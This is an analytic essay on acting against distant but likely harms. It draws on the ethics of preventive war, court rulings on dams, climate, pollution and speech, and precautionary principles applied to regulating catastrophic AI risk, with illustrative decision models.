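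Dipert expects justified preventive wars to be rare, but less rare as intelligence gathering improves. In earlier centuries, he points out, news that a government was under attack often came in a hand-carried paper, which could be forged, or in a story passed along by several people. If such evidence was good enough to justify a defensive war, equally good evidence of a future attack should be enough now, and satellites and intercepted messages may sometimes supply it. He also requires the government to have reason to think that its sources have usually been right before.

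The comparison with old messages is ingenious but imperfect. A message that an army has crossed the border reports something that has already happened, while a satellite photograph of missiles doesn't show what anyone will do with them. In one of Dipert's own examples, the Soviet Union acquired the hydrogen bomb in 1953, and President Eisenhower believed, against nearly all his civilian and military advisers, that the Soviets were not implacably belligerent and that the United States could deter them. Dipert thinks that events proved Eisenhower right. If so, most of the people best placed to judge Soviet intentions were wrong about them, despite knowing that the weapons existed.

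### Which threats count

David Luban (2016), a legal philosopher whose essay *Preventive War* first appeared in 2004, judges rules about war by the results they would have if states generally accepted them. He rejects a general doctrine that would let any state attack to forestall a developing threat, but accepts a restricted one that permits preventive war, under certain conditions, against serious threats from rogue states, meaning governments that disregard the rules others follow. He thinks the general doctrine would make wars too frequent and too routine.

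Luban also rules out going to war to protect an economic interest in a higher standard of living, or to meet a threat whose gravity has nothing to do with the target's deliberate actions. Without these limits, he argues, even a doctrine of preventive war meant for grave cases would justify too many wars. Suppose that Echor's population is growing so quickly that analysts expect it to overwhelm Echoa within a generation. The forecast might be excellent, but Luban would not let Echoa attack on that basis. His judgment would depend on what Echor had chosen to do, which Vergara does not specify in either of the two cases.

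In 2020, Jamal Nabulsi proposed a different replacement for imminence, a condition of "sufficient risk". Imminence would count only as part of the likelihood and size of the harm, so a state would no longer have to satisfy a separate test of time. This fits the annihilation variation well, because a larger loss can make up for a lower probability. In the year-nine variation, however, Echoa faces the same likelihood and the same loss whether or not it can safely wait, so a test of risk alone would give the same result in both versions. Another requirement, such as that force be a last resort, is needed to establish that Echoa should wait when it safely can.

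Dipert suspects that last resort is not a necessary condition of a just war. In one version of his example, you will largely lose the ability to attack the neighbour tomorrow, and he will have his weapon in a week. Dipert would let you attack today, although you are not yet in danger. But today is your last chance to act effectively, so the example supports a last-resort requirement based on the defender's final opportunity instead of the attacker's timetable.

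### Would such rules invite abuse?

A rule that lets states strike when they are confident enough tempts them to exaggerate, and it may make even honest states more dangerous to one another. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, develops this second worry, which Luban took from the strategist Thomas Schelling. Where states generally accept that nobody may attack first, each can usually wait safely, because its rival will probably wait too. Once they may attack first, each has more reason to fear an attack and knows that its rival does too. A state may then have to defend itself by striking a rival that was preparing to strike for the same reason.

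On this view, adopting the rule changes the probabilities that states are supposed to act on. Suppose Echoa announces that it will strike whenever it is 95% sure of a future attack. Echor, which had no plan to attack, now has a reason to prepare one, and its preparations will make Echoa more confident that an attack is coming. Shue allows an exception only for enemies who are determined to kill no matter what anyone else does, since a policy of striking first cannot make them more hostile. A policy that is vague about its targets, or that in practice hits others, will give those others a reason to strike first.

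Dipert replies with a computer simulation. It uses the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose between peace and attack. In each round a player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both attack than if both keep the peace. A well-known strategy, tit-for-tat, copies the opponent's last move. Dipert's baseline version also started a war at random 1 to 15% of the time and stopped attacking unprompted 5 to 15% of the time. His preventive strategy attacked in 10 to 90% of the cases when the opponent was going to attack within the next move or two. In 1 to 20% of cases it attacked an opponent who was not going to attack. Otherwise it played tit-for-tat.

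Dipert ran tournaments among dozens of such strategies for thousands of rounds. The preventive strategies often did better than tit-for-tat, and with some settings the two sides together suffered less destruction than under any similar strategy of retaliation. But once mistaken preventive attacks rose much above 10% of cases, total destruction increased, even if one player kept an advantage over the other. Dipert takes these results as a sign that a rule permitting preventive war need not lead to more war, and that states might need to be right about 90% of the time.

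The result refutes the claim that permission to strike first must always make matters worse, but it gives much less support to such a rule in the real world. Dipert says that the 10% limit was highly sensitive to the payoffs and other settings, and that a game this idealised cannot prove that any actual policy would work. The programmer also decides how often the players make mistakes, whereas real governments would have to achieve the 90% themselves. The simulated players looked only one or two moves ahead, and nobody has shown that governments can be that accurate years ahead. A fixed error rate also leaves out the worry about abuse, which is that permission to strike first would itself produce more false claims and more frightened rivals. Finally, the players can fight for thousands of rounds, but a destroyed state cannot recover in a later one.

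A 10% limit on mistakes would also be harder to meet than one would expect from Echoa's 95%. If governments that claim to be 95% sure turn out to be right three times in four, a quarter of their preventive wars will be mistakes. Dipert's second test, the past record of the sources, is the more useful safeguard because it checks how often such claims have proved true.

Dipert also thinks that a state that promised never to strike first would encourage an enemy to build up its weapons until the moment it attacked. This is a real drawback of an absolute ban, especially against enemies whom the threat of retaliation does not deter. But a state can decline to make that promise without adopting a rule that permits preventive war whenever it feels sure enough of a future attack.

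Dipert reads Grotius as permitting preventive war in rare cases, when a state has "moral certainty" of a future attack and not merely fear of one. Reichberg and Syse (2025), in *Preventive war is wrong*, draw on Grotius to argue that the attacks on Iran in June 2025 were wrongful preventive war. Feeling sure is easy to confuse with having good grounds, and a frightened government will usually describe its fear as certainty and may believe it.

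For this reason Dipert would have governments submit their evidence to outsiders. He does not think a state needs the Security Council's permission, but if it cannot persuade like-minded countries, especially ones with their own intelligence services, it probably does not know enough to attack. This is a sensible check, but it can fail when allies share the same mistake. Inspectors never found the weapons stockpiles that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was meant to eliminate, yet Dipert thinks the support of Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to pass the test. He does count the opposition of France, Germany, Russia and Mexico as evidence against the invasion, and he doubts that the case for war was adequate in other respects.

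## How have courts treated harm that is likely but distant?

Judges have decided whether a distant danger counts as imminent in disputes over a dam, greenhouse gases, toxic waste and political speech. Much of the difference in their answers depends on the proposed response to the danger, such as breaking a treaty, cleaning up pollution or imprisoning a speaker.

### A dam on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty to build a system of dams and locks together on the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. A canal would carry most of the river to a large power station at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, and a second dam at Nagymaros, in Hungary, would even out the flow downstream. Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros in May 1989, after intense criticism at home, and abandoned that dam in October. By then the Gabčíkovo dam was about 85% complete. Czechoslovakia later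 dammed the river on its own territory and sent 80 to 90% of the water down the canal. Slovakia inherited the dispute when it became independent in 1993.

Hungary pleaded "ecological necessity". The Gabčíkovo plant was meant to store water in a 60-square-kilometre reservoir and release it through the turbines twice a day, when demand for electricity peaked. Hungary predicted that groundwater would fall, sand would clog the old riverbed, and the floodplain's plants and animals would die out. It also argued that erosion of the riverbed below Nagymaros would reduce the yield of the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

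International law excuses a state for breaking an obligation out of necessity only under strict conditions. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), Hungary and Slovakia both accepted conditions drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. The breach must be the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril", it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state, and the state pleading necessity must not have helped to create the situation. Even a successful plea would not have ended the treaty between the two states, and Hungary accepted that it would still owe compensation.

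The court readily agreed that Hungary had an essential interest in its natural environment. In paragraph 54, it equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity" and held that merely fearing a possible peril was not enough. But it allowed that a long-term peril might count as imminent if it was established that its realisation, "however far off it might be", was no less "certain and inevitable" for being distant.

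This passage comes close to Vergara's view that near-certainty can replace closeness in time. But the threshold is so high that a state that was 95% sure of a disaster might not meet it, and a state that feared a 10% chance certainly would not. The state must also convince others of the danger, because the court held that a state is not the sole judge of its own necessity.

Hungary fell well short of this standard. The court found in paragraph 55 that the dangers from the reservoir above Nagymaros were mostly long-term and, "above all", uncertain, because they depended on how far the plants would run in peak mode and the two states had not settled the final operating rules. The threat to Budapest's wells looked more pressing, but dredging for building materials had already deepened that stretch of river before 1980, so much of the damage could not be due to the dam. Around Gabčíkovo, the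 court added in paragraph 56, the harm would come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo works were finished.

The Academy's report reveals a weakness in the court's test. If good evidence can appear only after a dam is running, a state can't prove the danger beforehand, however real it is. This weakness probably did Hungary little injustice, because it wasn't clear that the harm had to be prevented before the dam was finished. Many of the dangers depended on running the plant in peak mode, and Czechoslovakia had offered in October 1989 to negotiate limits on peak operation or rule it out. If finishing the dam had made the harm irreversible, Hungary would have needed proof that nobody could yet have.

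Hungary also had less drastic options. It could have put gravel into the river below Nagymaros to counter erosion, treated river water for Budapest, or built works to regulate the flow into the old riverbed. Treating the water would clearly have cost more, but the court did not accept the extra cost as a reason to break the treaty. Hungary had also signed a protocol in February 1989 to speed up the project by 15 months, only to suspend work three months later. The court concluded that Hungary had helped to bring about any state of necessity, so it would have lost even if it had proved the peril. For these reasons, the judges did not have to decide which side's science was better.

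Harrington (2022), in *The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Judgment after a Quarter Century*, values the ruling because the court accepted that environmental harm could support a plea of necessity in other circumstances. She attributes Hungary's defeat to inadequate claims about how grave the harm was and when it would occur. The court mentioned both, but it put more weight on uncertainty. Its remarks about distant but inevitable perils were therefore only a concession in a case that Hungary lost on other grounds.

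### Dutch emissions

Harrington counts a Dutch climate case among the later rulings that developed ideas from the Danube judgment, but the Dutch judges required much less than certainty about distant harm.

Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch State for cutting greenhouse gases too slowly. Until 2011 the government aimed to cut emissions to 30% below their 1990 level by 2020. It then replaced this with a 20% target for the European Union as a whole. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, had reported in 2007 that developed countries would need cuts of 25 to 40% by 2020 to keep warming below 2°C. Urgenda asked the courts to order a cut of at least 25%. It won in 2015, again on appeal in 2018, and finally in the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (*Climate case Urgenda*, 2019).

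The European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life in Article 2 and private and family life in Article 8. The European Court of Human Rights has held that these articles oblige a government to take suitable measures when it knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people. The Dutch State argued that the articles gave no protection against a danger that was global, threatened the population at large and would arise only decades later.

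The Supreme Court of the Netherlands rejected this reading of "immediate" and held that the word describes a risk that directly threatens the persons involved, even if the harm is distant. Climate change met this condition because it could seriously endanger people already living in the Netherlands, and a sharp rise in sea level could make part of the country uninhabitable. The judges required only "a sufficiently genuine possibility" that the risk would materialise, which they considered consistent with the precautionary principle. They did not use high probability to make up for distance, because they did not read the Convention as requiring the harm to be near in time.

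They also had a reason for insisting on cuts by 2020. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, and the full warming from today's emissions arrives only thirty to forty years later. If the world can emit only a fixed amount more, every year of delay makes the later cuts steeper. Suppose a country emits 10 units a year and has 100 units left. If it starts now, it can cut emissions steadily to zero over twenty years. If it waits five years, it will have 50 units left and must cut twice as fast, reaching zero in ten years.

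The State accepted this science and the need to reduce emissions. It planned to catch up later, with a 49% cut by 2030 and 95% by 2050. The judges held that the State had to explain why a slower start was still safe, and found that it had not. In the Danube case, by contrast, Hungary had to prove that the danger justified acting. A party that has to prove its case about a distant and uncertain harm will often lose, so the outcome often depends on whether the court requires proof from those who want to act or those who want to wait.

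Urgenda is a weaker precedent for disputed forecasts, because the two sides agreed about the danger. The ruling was also novel in 2019, since the European Court of Human Rights had not yet decided a climate case. The judges ordered only the lowest cut in the 25 to 40% range and let the government choose how to achieve it. The Convention does not require a state to accept an impossible or disproportionate burden, but the government had not argued in the lower court that larger cuts would impose one. The State also had to pay Urgenda's court costs, which were around 3,000 euros according to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)*.

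### Waste in the ground

American hazardous-waste law requires an imminent threat, but the injury itself can come later. Under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976, private citizens may sue anyone who has contributed to the handling or disposal of waste that "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to health or the environment". A court may then order that person to stop, clean up, or both.

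In 1988, KFC Western found petroleum in the soil during building work at its Kentucky Fried Chicken restaurant in Los Angeles. On the county's orders, it spent $211,000 removing the contaminated earth. Three years later it sued the previous owners, Alan and Margaret Meghrig, for the money. In *Meghrig et al. v. KFC Western, Inc* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the company because the waste had to endanger somebody when the suit began, and the company had already removed it.

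The justices took "imminent" to mean that an endangerment "threaten[s] to occur immediately", but they also quoted an appeals court's remark that the threat must be "present now", although its impact "may not be felt until later". They did not need the remark to decide the case, because no threat remained. The remark mattered more in a case from Maine, where a chemical plant at Orrington had put tons of mercury-laden waste into the Penobscot River between 1967 and 2000. Two environmental groups sued Mallinckrodt, which had owned the plant until 1982.

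Mercury in the lower river's sediment was five times as concentrated as in a comparable river nearby. Microscopic organisms were converting it into methylmercury, which attacks the nervous system, is especially harmful to a developing foetus and builds up in animals along the food chain. The groups' main expert, an aquatic biologist, thought it "highly likely" that the harm would prove real and severe, but he admitted he had not yet done the research to know. Federal and state regulators had published preliminary standards under which that part of the river would have needed no cleanup.

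The two groups that sued in *Maine People's Alliance and Natural Resources Defense Council v. Mallinckrodt, Inc* won. Selya (2006) wrote for the appeals court that citizens may sue when there is a "reasonable prospect" of a serious, near-term threat. In a footnote he explained that the threat must be close at hand, "even if the perceived harm is not". If someone releases a carcinogen today and it may cause cancer in twenty years, the threat is near-term although the illness is distant. The trial judge ordered Mallinckrodt to pay for a study of whether the mercury was doing harm, with laboratory work likely to cost around $4 million, and left any decision about a cleanup until after the study. The low standard of proof was easier to accept because the company first had to pay for better evidence.

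Once poison is in the environment, this reading of "imminent" rules out very few claims because the harm is distant. But the provision applies only if somebody has already handled or disposed of the waste. If a company plans to build a factory in ten years, nobody can sue it under this provision today, even if the factory is almost certain to pollute.

### Speech and revolution

Free-speech law moved in the opposite direction. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but the Supreme Court has never treated this as an absolute ban. In 1919 it allowed the government to punish speech that created a "clear and present danger" of a harm that Congress could lawfully prevent. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the justices had to decide how present the danger must be.

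The government prosecuted eleven leaders of the American Communist Party under the Smith Act of 1940, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Prosecutors charged them with conspiring to teach and advocate a revolution, and to organise a party for that purpose, but not with attempting one. A jury convicted all eleven, and most received five years in prison.

The Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Vinson, writing for four justices, denied that the government had to wait "until the putsch is about to be executed". He adopted a formula from Learned Hand, who had heard the case in the appeals court. A court should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech. The government may therefore act when the gravity of the harm, multiplied by its probability, outweighs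 the loss of freedom. The formula does not include the date of the harm, so a sufficiently grave danger can justify punishment long before it is near.

Hand had used a similar calculation in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. He proposed that an owner is negligent for omitting a precaution that would cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This works fairly well for barges, because they break loose often enough for people to judge the risk, and a mistaken ruling usually costs the owner only money. Nobody had comparable experience of communist revolutions in the United States. Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions, but he doubted that judges could apply a test of danger in such a case, because they would have to weigh "imponderables" about world politics that baffled professional diplomats. Justice Douglas, who dissented,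 thought American communists were "miserable merchants of unwanted ideas" with little following.

The court replaced this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, said at a filmed rally, where some of the men were armed, that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people. Ohio convicted him of advocating violence for political ends. The justices unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of violence or lawbreaking only if the speaker's words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it.

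Under this rule, high probability cannot replace imminence. In 1973 the court applied the rule to Gregory Hess, an anti-war protester in Indiana who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later", or perhaps "again". The justices held that, at worst, he had advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time", which the state could not punish.

The *Brandenburg* opinion is short, barely explains why the court tightened the standard, and even cites *Dennis* in support of the new rule. But there was good reason for the change, because the overthrow of a government is so grave that under Hand's formula a very small probability of it could justify prison. That left little protection for any group that talked about revolution. The case of Echoa raised the same problem.

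After *Dennis*, prosecutors applied its formula broadly, charging more than a hundred lesser figures in the Communist Party. In *Yates v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of fourteen of them and required the government to prove that a defendant had urged people to act, not merely taught that revolution was right in theory. By 1969 the feared revolution had not come, though a defender of *Dennis* could argue that the prosecutions helped prevent it.

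Justice Brandeis had also argued in 1927 that a danger from speech is not clear and present if there is still time to answer the speaker, because the remedy is then "more speech, not enforced silence". The argument for using milder means is especially strong for speech, because speech causes violence only if listeners decide to act on it.

### Why the answers differ

Across the four bodies of law, courts have generally been readier to act on distant harm when the remedy was a duty to reduce or investigate pollution than when it was a prison sentence or permission to break a treaty. This makes sense if courts are allowing for their own mistakes. If the Dutch cuts had proved unnecessary, the State would have spent money early on reductions it planned to make anyway. Someone who spends five years in prison for advocating a revolution that never comes cannot get those years back. And if one state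 may abandon a treaty because of a disputed forecast, its partners can do the same whenever a treaty becomes inconvenient.

The cases also differ in how the harm comes about. Mercury and carbon dioxide cause damage without anyone making a further decision, whereas Brandenburg's speech could cause harm only if his listeners chose to act. Perhaps courts accept distant harms from physical processes more readily than distant harms from human choices, whatever the remedy. The Danube case suggests that this explanation is incomplete. A dam also harms a river by physical processes, yet the International Court of Justice wanted certainty before it would excuse a breach. The comparison is imperfect, since Hungary's evidence was much weaker than Urgenda's and Hungary had recently asked to build faster. *Dennis* is also an exception, because the US Supreme Court let the gravity and probability of the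 harm justify punishment, although it later changed course.

None of these courts simply accepted high probability in place of imminence. The Dutch and American pollution cases required only a genuine possibility or a reasonable prospect of harm, even if the harm was distant and not very probable. Free-speech law since 1969 has required that harm be imminent, even when it is nearly certain. Only the Danube judgment lets certainty substitute for imminence, and its standard is so strict that a state could seldom meet it with a forecast.

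## Do precautionary principles depend on imminence or probability?

The Dutch judges who ordered faster emission cuts thought their ruling was consistent with the precautionary principle, a family of rules that allow or require action against serious harm before the harm is scientifically established. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, governments may not put off cost-effective measures merely because scientists are not yet fully certain.

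The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, divides any precautionary principle into a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, each of which can vary. A strict version might ban any activity that could cause irreversible harm. A milder one might require people to replace an activity with a feasible alternative if there is some scientific evidence that it will cause such harm. In Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, the harm is serious or irreversible damage, the evidence can fall short of full certainty, and the precaution is any cost-effective measure.

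None of these versions specifies when the harm must occur. In Steel's typical case, someone would gain in the short term from an activity whose harm is uncertain or distant in space or time. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) treats distance in time as a reason for such a rule, because politicians tend to delay without good reason when the burdens of acting are immediate and the benefits come much later.

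The usual versions also require less than proof. In 1991, when scientists agreed less about the human causes of climate change than they do now, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations explained why small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." But Principle 15 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so someone can accept it and still hold that a bare possibility of harm doesn't justify any action.

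### Precaution and confidence

Precautionary principles were a response to ignorance, which makes them awkward for people who argue that an AI catastrophe is probable. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) relies on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities. A political scientist could be persuaded to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on it. Sunstein suspects that AI is similar, and doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the probability that it will cause horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

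Someone who trusts an estimate that catastrophe is 60% likely can weigh that risk against the downsides of restricting AI development, as she would with any other risk, without a precautionary principle. She may need the principle if she cannot estimate the probability, but then she cannot also claim that catastrophe is likely.

A supporter of limits can still use both arguments if she keeps them separate. She can say that her own estimate is 60%, and that a listener who distrusts all such estimates has no grounds for confidence that AI is safe either. But she cannot use the 60% to show how serious the danger is and then appeal to uncertainty when asked where the figure came from. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* avoids this mistake. According to the paper, most experts who warn of extinction do not call it highly probable, and the paper bases its legal argument on the uncertainty.

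Caution can also make sense when probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes pessimism about unknown probabilities from risk avoidance, which means giving extra weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. A homeowner avoids risk in this sense when she pays more for fire insurance than her average loss from fire. Someone who firmly puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could therefore favour strict limits even if the average outcome would be slightly better without them.

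### Choosing by the worst outcome

The most cautious rule for decisions under uncertainty is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must either leave AI training unrestricted or impose strict limits, and advanced AI would turn out to be either controllable or uncontrollable. The numbers in this table are invented, and 0 stands for life roughly as it is now.

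| Policy | AI is controllable | AI is uncontrollable | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | +100 | −900 | −900 |
| Strict limits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximin favours strict limits because their worst outcome, 0, is better than −900. It would still favour them if the possible gain were +100,000, or if the chance of AI being uncontrollable were only one in a million, because it compares only the worst outcomes.

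If the government can put a probability on AI being uncontrollable, it can compare the two policies' average payoffs. These are equal at 10%, because a 90% chance of gaining 100 then balances a 10% chance of losing 900. Someone who is confident that the probability is 60% would choose strict limits without needing maximin. It may even be enough to know that the probability lies between two values, which Sunstein calls bounded uncertainty. With these payoffs, strict limits have the better average throughout a range of 20% to 70%, and the worse average throughout a range of 1% to 5%. The government needs a rule for unknown probabilities only if its range includes 10%. Sunstein thinks that complete uncertainty is rare in regulation, so maximin may apply less often than its supporters expect.

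The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted form of maximin in 2006. In an example of his that Sunstein quotes, option A will bring you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B seems the sensible choice. Gardiner takes three conditions for using the rule from John Rawls, the political philosopher:

1. The chooser has no reliable information about the probabilities.
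2. She cares little about what she could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options she rejects have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

Extinction is plainly an outcome people could hardly accept, and one can at least argue that we lack reliable probabilities. It is much harder to claim that people care little about what they would give up. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that not building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would prevent any harm from it but would also forgo its "massive benefits". Someone with an incurable disease may care a great deal about those benefits. Limits that left medical AI alone would come closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions than a halt to all AI progress.

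Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions for using maximin. Sunstein replies that rapid cuts in emissions could make energy much more expensive and increase poverty, and that the example of modified crops now looks badly out of date. That example is a useful warning, because thoughtful people once considered the danger from these crops realistic enough to justify maximin.

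In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2005) proposed the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When people face catastrophic risks to which they cannot assign probabilities, regulators might do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them, a rule known as maximin. In his more guarded 2024 essay, he says regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by eliminating it. He imagines a society that faces a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability and could remove each at a high cost. If it followed maximin, it might spend everything on a few of them and have nothing left to prevent an extremely bad harm with a 90% chance of occurring. He still thinks strong protective measures against an unknown probability of genuine catastrophe, including one from AI,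 are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

Sometimes regulators cannot list all the possible outcomes. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a residual state for everything nobody has thought of and gives it a weight. Roughly, the safe option is better if that weight times the safe option's minimum advantage in the residual state exceeds the risky option's advantage across the listed states. If the risky option is better by 10 in the listed states and the safe one is better by at least 200 in the residual state, the safe option wins when the weight is above 5%. Somebody still has to choose the weight and the minimum advantage. The usual case for caution also assumes that most surprises are bad, and people who expect AI to produce unforeseen cures would dispute that.

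### Catastrophe on both sides

Critics of precaution have their best argument against the table's assumption that strict limits are safe. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He takes the point of view of people already alive and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In the online version, he acknowledges leaving out the perspective of someone who wants above all to minimise existential risk. This is a large omission, because if everyone now alive dies of disease or old age, their descendants can carry on, whereas extinction would leave no descendants.

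Delay could also let a less careful developer take the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) cites an example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Shortly after a public call for a moratorium on superintelligence, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards building it, with investments of more than $53 billion. If a careless rival would build uncontrollable AI anyway, strict limits in one country could also result in −900. Both policies would then have the same worst outcome, so maximin would not favour either.

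An agreement between the rivals would remove this difficulty, but economists disagree about whether fear of catastrophe would lead to one. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe would hurt every competitor, so the harm cancels out when each decides when to deploy, and a greater danger does not slow the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* finds that a mutual moratorium can serve a state's own interests when the harm from losing control would exceed the state's expected gain from supremacy. These results may be compatible, because a state gains little safety by holding back while its rival carries on, but a moratorium would stop both.

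Defenders of precaution usually reply first that it should be proportionate, so that drastic measures require a more plausible and more severe threat than mild ones do. Proportionality allows for licences and safety tests as well as bans. Steel thinks this reply does not answer the critics without a more precise account of proportionality, because even a mild measure can have a side effect harmful enough to call for its own precautions.

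Another common reply is that a threat must pass a threshold of plausibility before the principle applies. When California considered a bill in 2024 to regulate the most powerful models, an industry group complained that it would make developers engage in "speculative fiction". A threshold should exclude fiction, but it need not require scientists to agree. In a dispute over asbestos, World Trade Organization judges held that a government may rely on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". The AI threat would probably pass that test, since over a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. But the danger from a careless rival might pass it too, and the principle would then support arguments both for and against a ban.

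Steel's own solution is to require consistency, meaning that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also recommend against it. His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the principle could not justify if no version of it could consistently recommend the war. Among the precautions that meet this requirement, he would prefer the less costly ones.

This requirement is hard to meet for AI. A rule that governments should prohibit whatever might plausibly lead to human extinction could also rule out a ban on AI development in one country, because the ban might let a careless rival build the dangerous system first. Supporters of the ban cannot easily dismiss this risk, since the rival's system would be dangerous for the same reasons as the one they want to stop. An international ban that also bound the rival would do better, unless enforcing it created a comparable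 danger, such as war between nuclear powers.

A precautionary principle that covers any serious harm to health also counts against a ban on AI development that delays new medicines. If the principle covers only extinction, it may allow the ban, but the ban's supporters have to explain why the chance of extinction should count for so much more than deaths that better medicine would have prevented. They could appeal to future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out of his calculation.

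Supporters of a ban would also have to show that less drastic measures would not work. Scher and colleagues argue that since nobody knows where the dangerous thresholds lie, governments should set conservative limits rather than risk crossing them. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially, but think it might not be enough, and they want world leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. Leaders would need at least rough estimates for that comparison, so they could not decide how long to pause on the basis of uncertainty alone.

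### Do states already have a duty to act?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI as a precaution against extinction. The precautionary principle began in environmental law, but later treaties applied it to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and the paper infers that it now covers dangerous technologies in general. This is disputed, and a World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general international law.

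The paper argues that precaution is a duty, though many lawyers think it only permits states to act. It cites a 2011 opinion in which judges of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must take care where there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even if the scientific evidence is insufficient. It also cites the right to life, under which the UN Human Rights Committee requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if they are not imminent. In a case against Australia, the committee considered dangers that rising seas were expected to pose in ten to fifteen years.

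This is a reasonable argument for some regulation, though it extends decisions about pollution and floods to a threat whose existence scientists still dispute. Under the duty it describes, states must assess the dangers and set up licensing and supervision, but each can choose its means. The paper leaves specific forms of regulation to later work, so it does not claim that states must ban frontier training runs.

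One interpretation of the precautionary principle would require developers to prove that a system is safe before they proceed. If nobody knew how to prove this, the requirement would work as a ban. According to the paper, it would be logical to put this burden on developers because they are best placed to understand their products, but the interpretation does not yet have enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to reverse the burden of proof in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills.

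The Rio wording's requirement that measures be cost-effective does not settle the matter either. According to the paper, a cost-effective measure is the cheapest way to reach a given goal, and whether the goal is worth its cost is a separate question. The principle does not specify which goal a state must adopt. Licensing may be the cheapest way to make extinction less likely, but perhaps only a ban would remove every plausible route to it.

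A state that chose a ban for itself would be in a stronger legal position, because even on the weaker reading, under which precaution only permits action, the principle could help it defend the ban against trade-law complaints. A licensing authority could also refuse a particular training run if the developer could not show adequate safeguards.

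## When is acting now better than waiting?

A licensing authority that can refuse training runs still has to decide whether to start refusing them now or wait for a warning. A simple model shows that a high probability of catastrophe doesn't settle the choice in favour of starting now.

### A model with two dates

The model is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. Suppose that a danger is real with probability *p*, and that a real danger leads to a catastrophe with a loss of *L* unless prevented. A government can restrict the dangerous activity now or later, and the restriction causes a loss of *c* either way. A restriction that starts now would prevent the catastrophe with probability *e*₁, and one that starts later would do so with probability *e*₂. Before the later date, the government receives a warning if and only if the danger is real.

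If the government acts now, it pays *c* for certain and may still suffer the catastrophe. Its expected loss is

*c* + *p*(1 − *e*₁)*L*.

If it waits, it pays for a restriction only when the danger is real, so its expected loss is

*p*[*c* + (1 − *e*₂)*L*].

Acting now is better when

*c*(1 − *p*) < *pL*(*e*₁ − *e*₂).

Waiting lets the government avoid the burden of an unnecessary restriction (the left side), but a late restriction may work less well (the right side).

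Let *L* be 100 and *c* be 5. If the danger has a 10% chance of being real, acting now is better only if effectiveness would fall by more than 45 percentage points, for example from 80% to below 35%. If the danger has a 90% chance of being real, a fall of about 0.6 points is enough.

But if a restriction would be just as effective later, the right side is zero and waiting is better at any probability short of certainty. For example, if the danger has a 90% probability and a restriction works 80% of the time at either date, the expected loss is 23 from acting now and 22.5 from waiting. A high probability makes a government less willing to lose effectiveness by waiting, but it is no reason to start early if waiting would lose none, as in the version of Echoa's case where a defence in year nine would work equally well.

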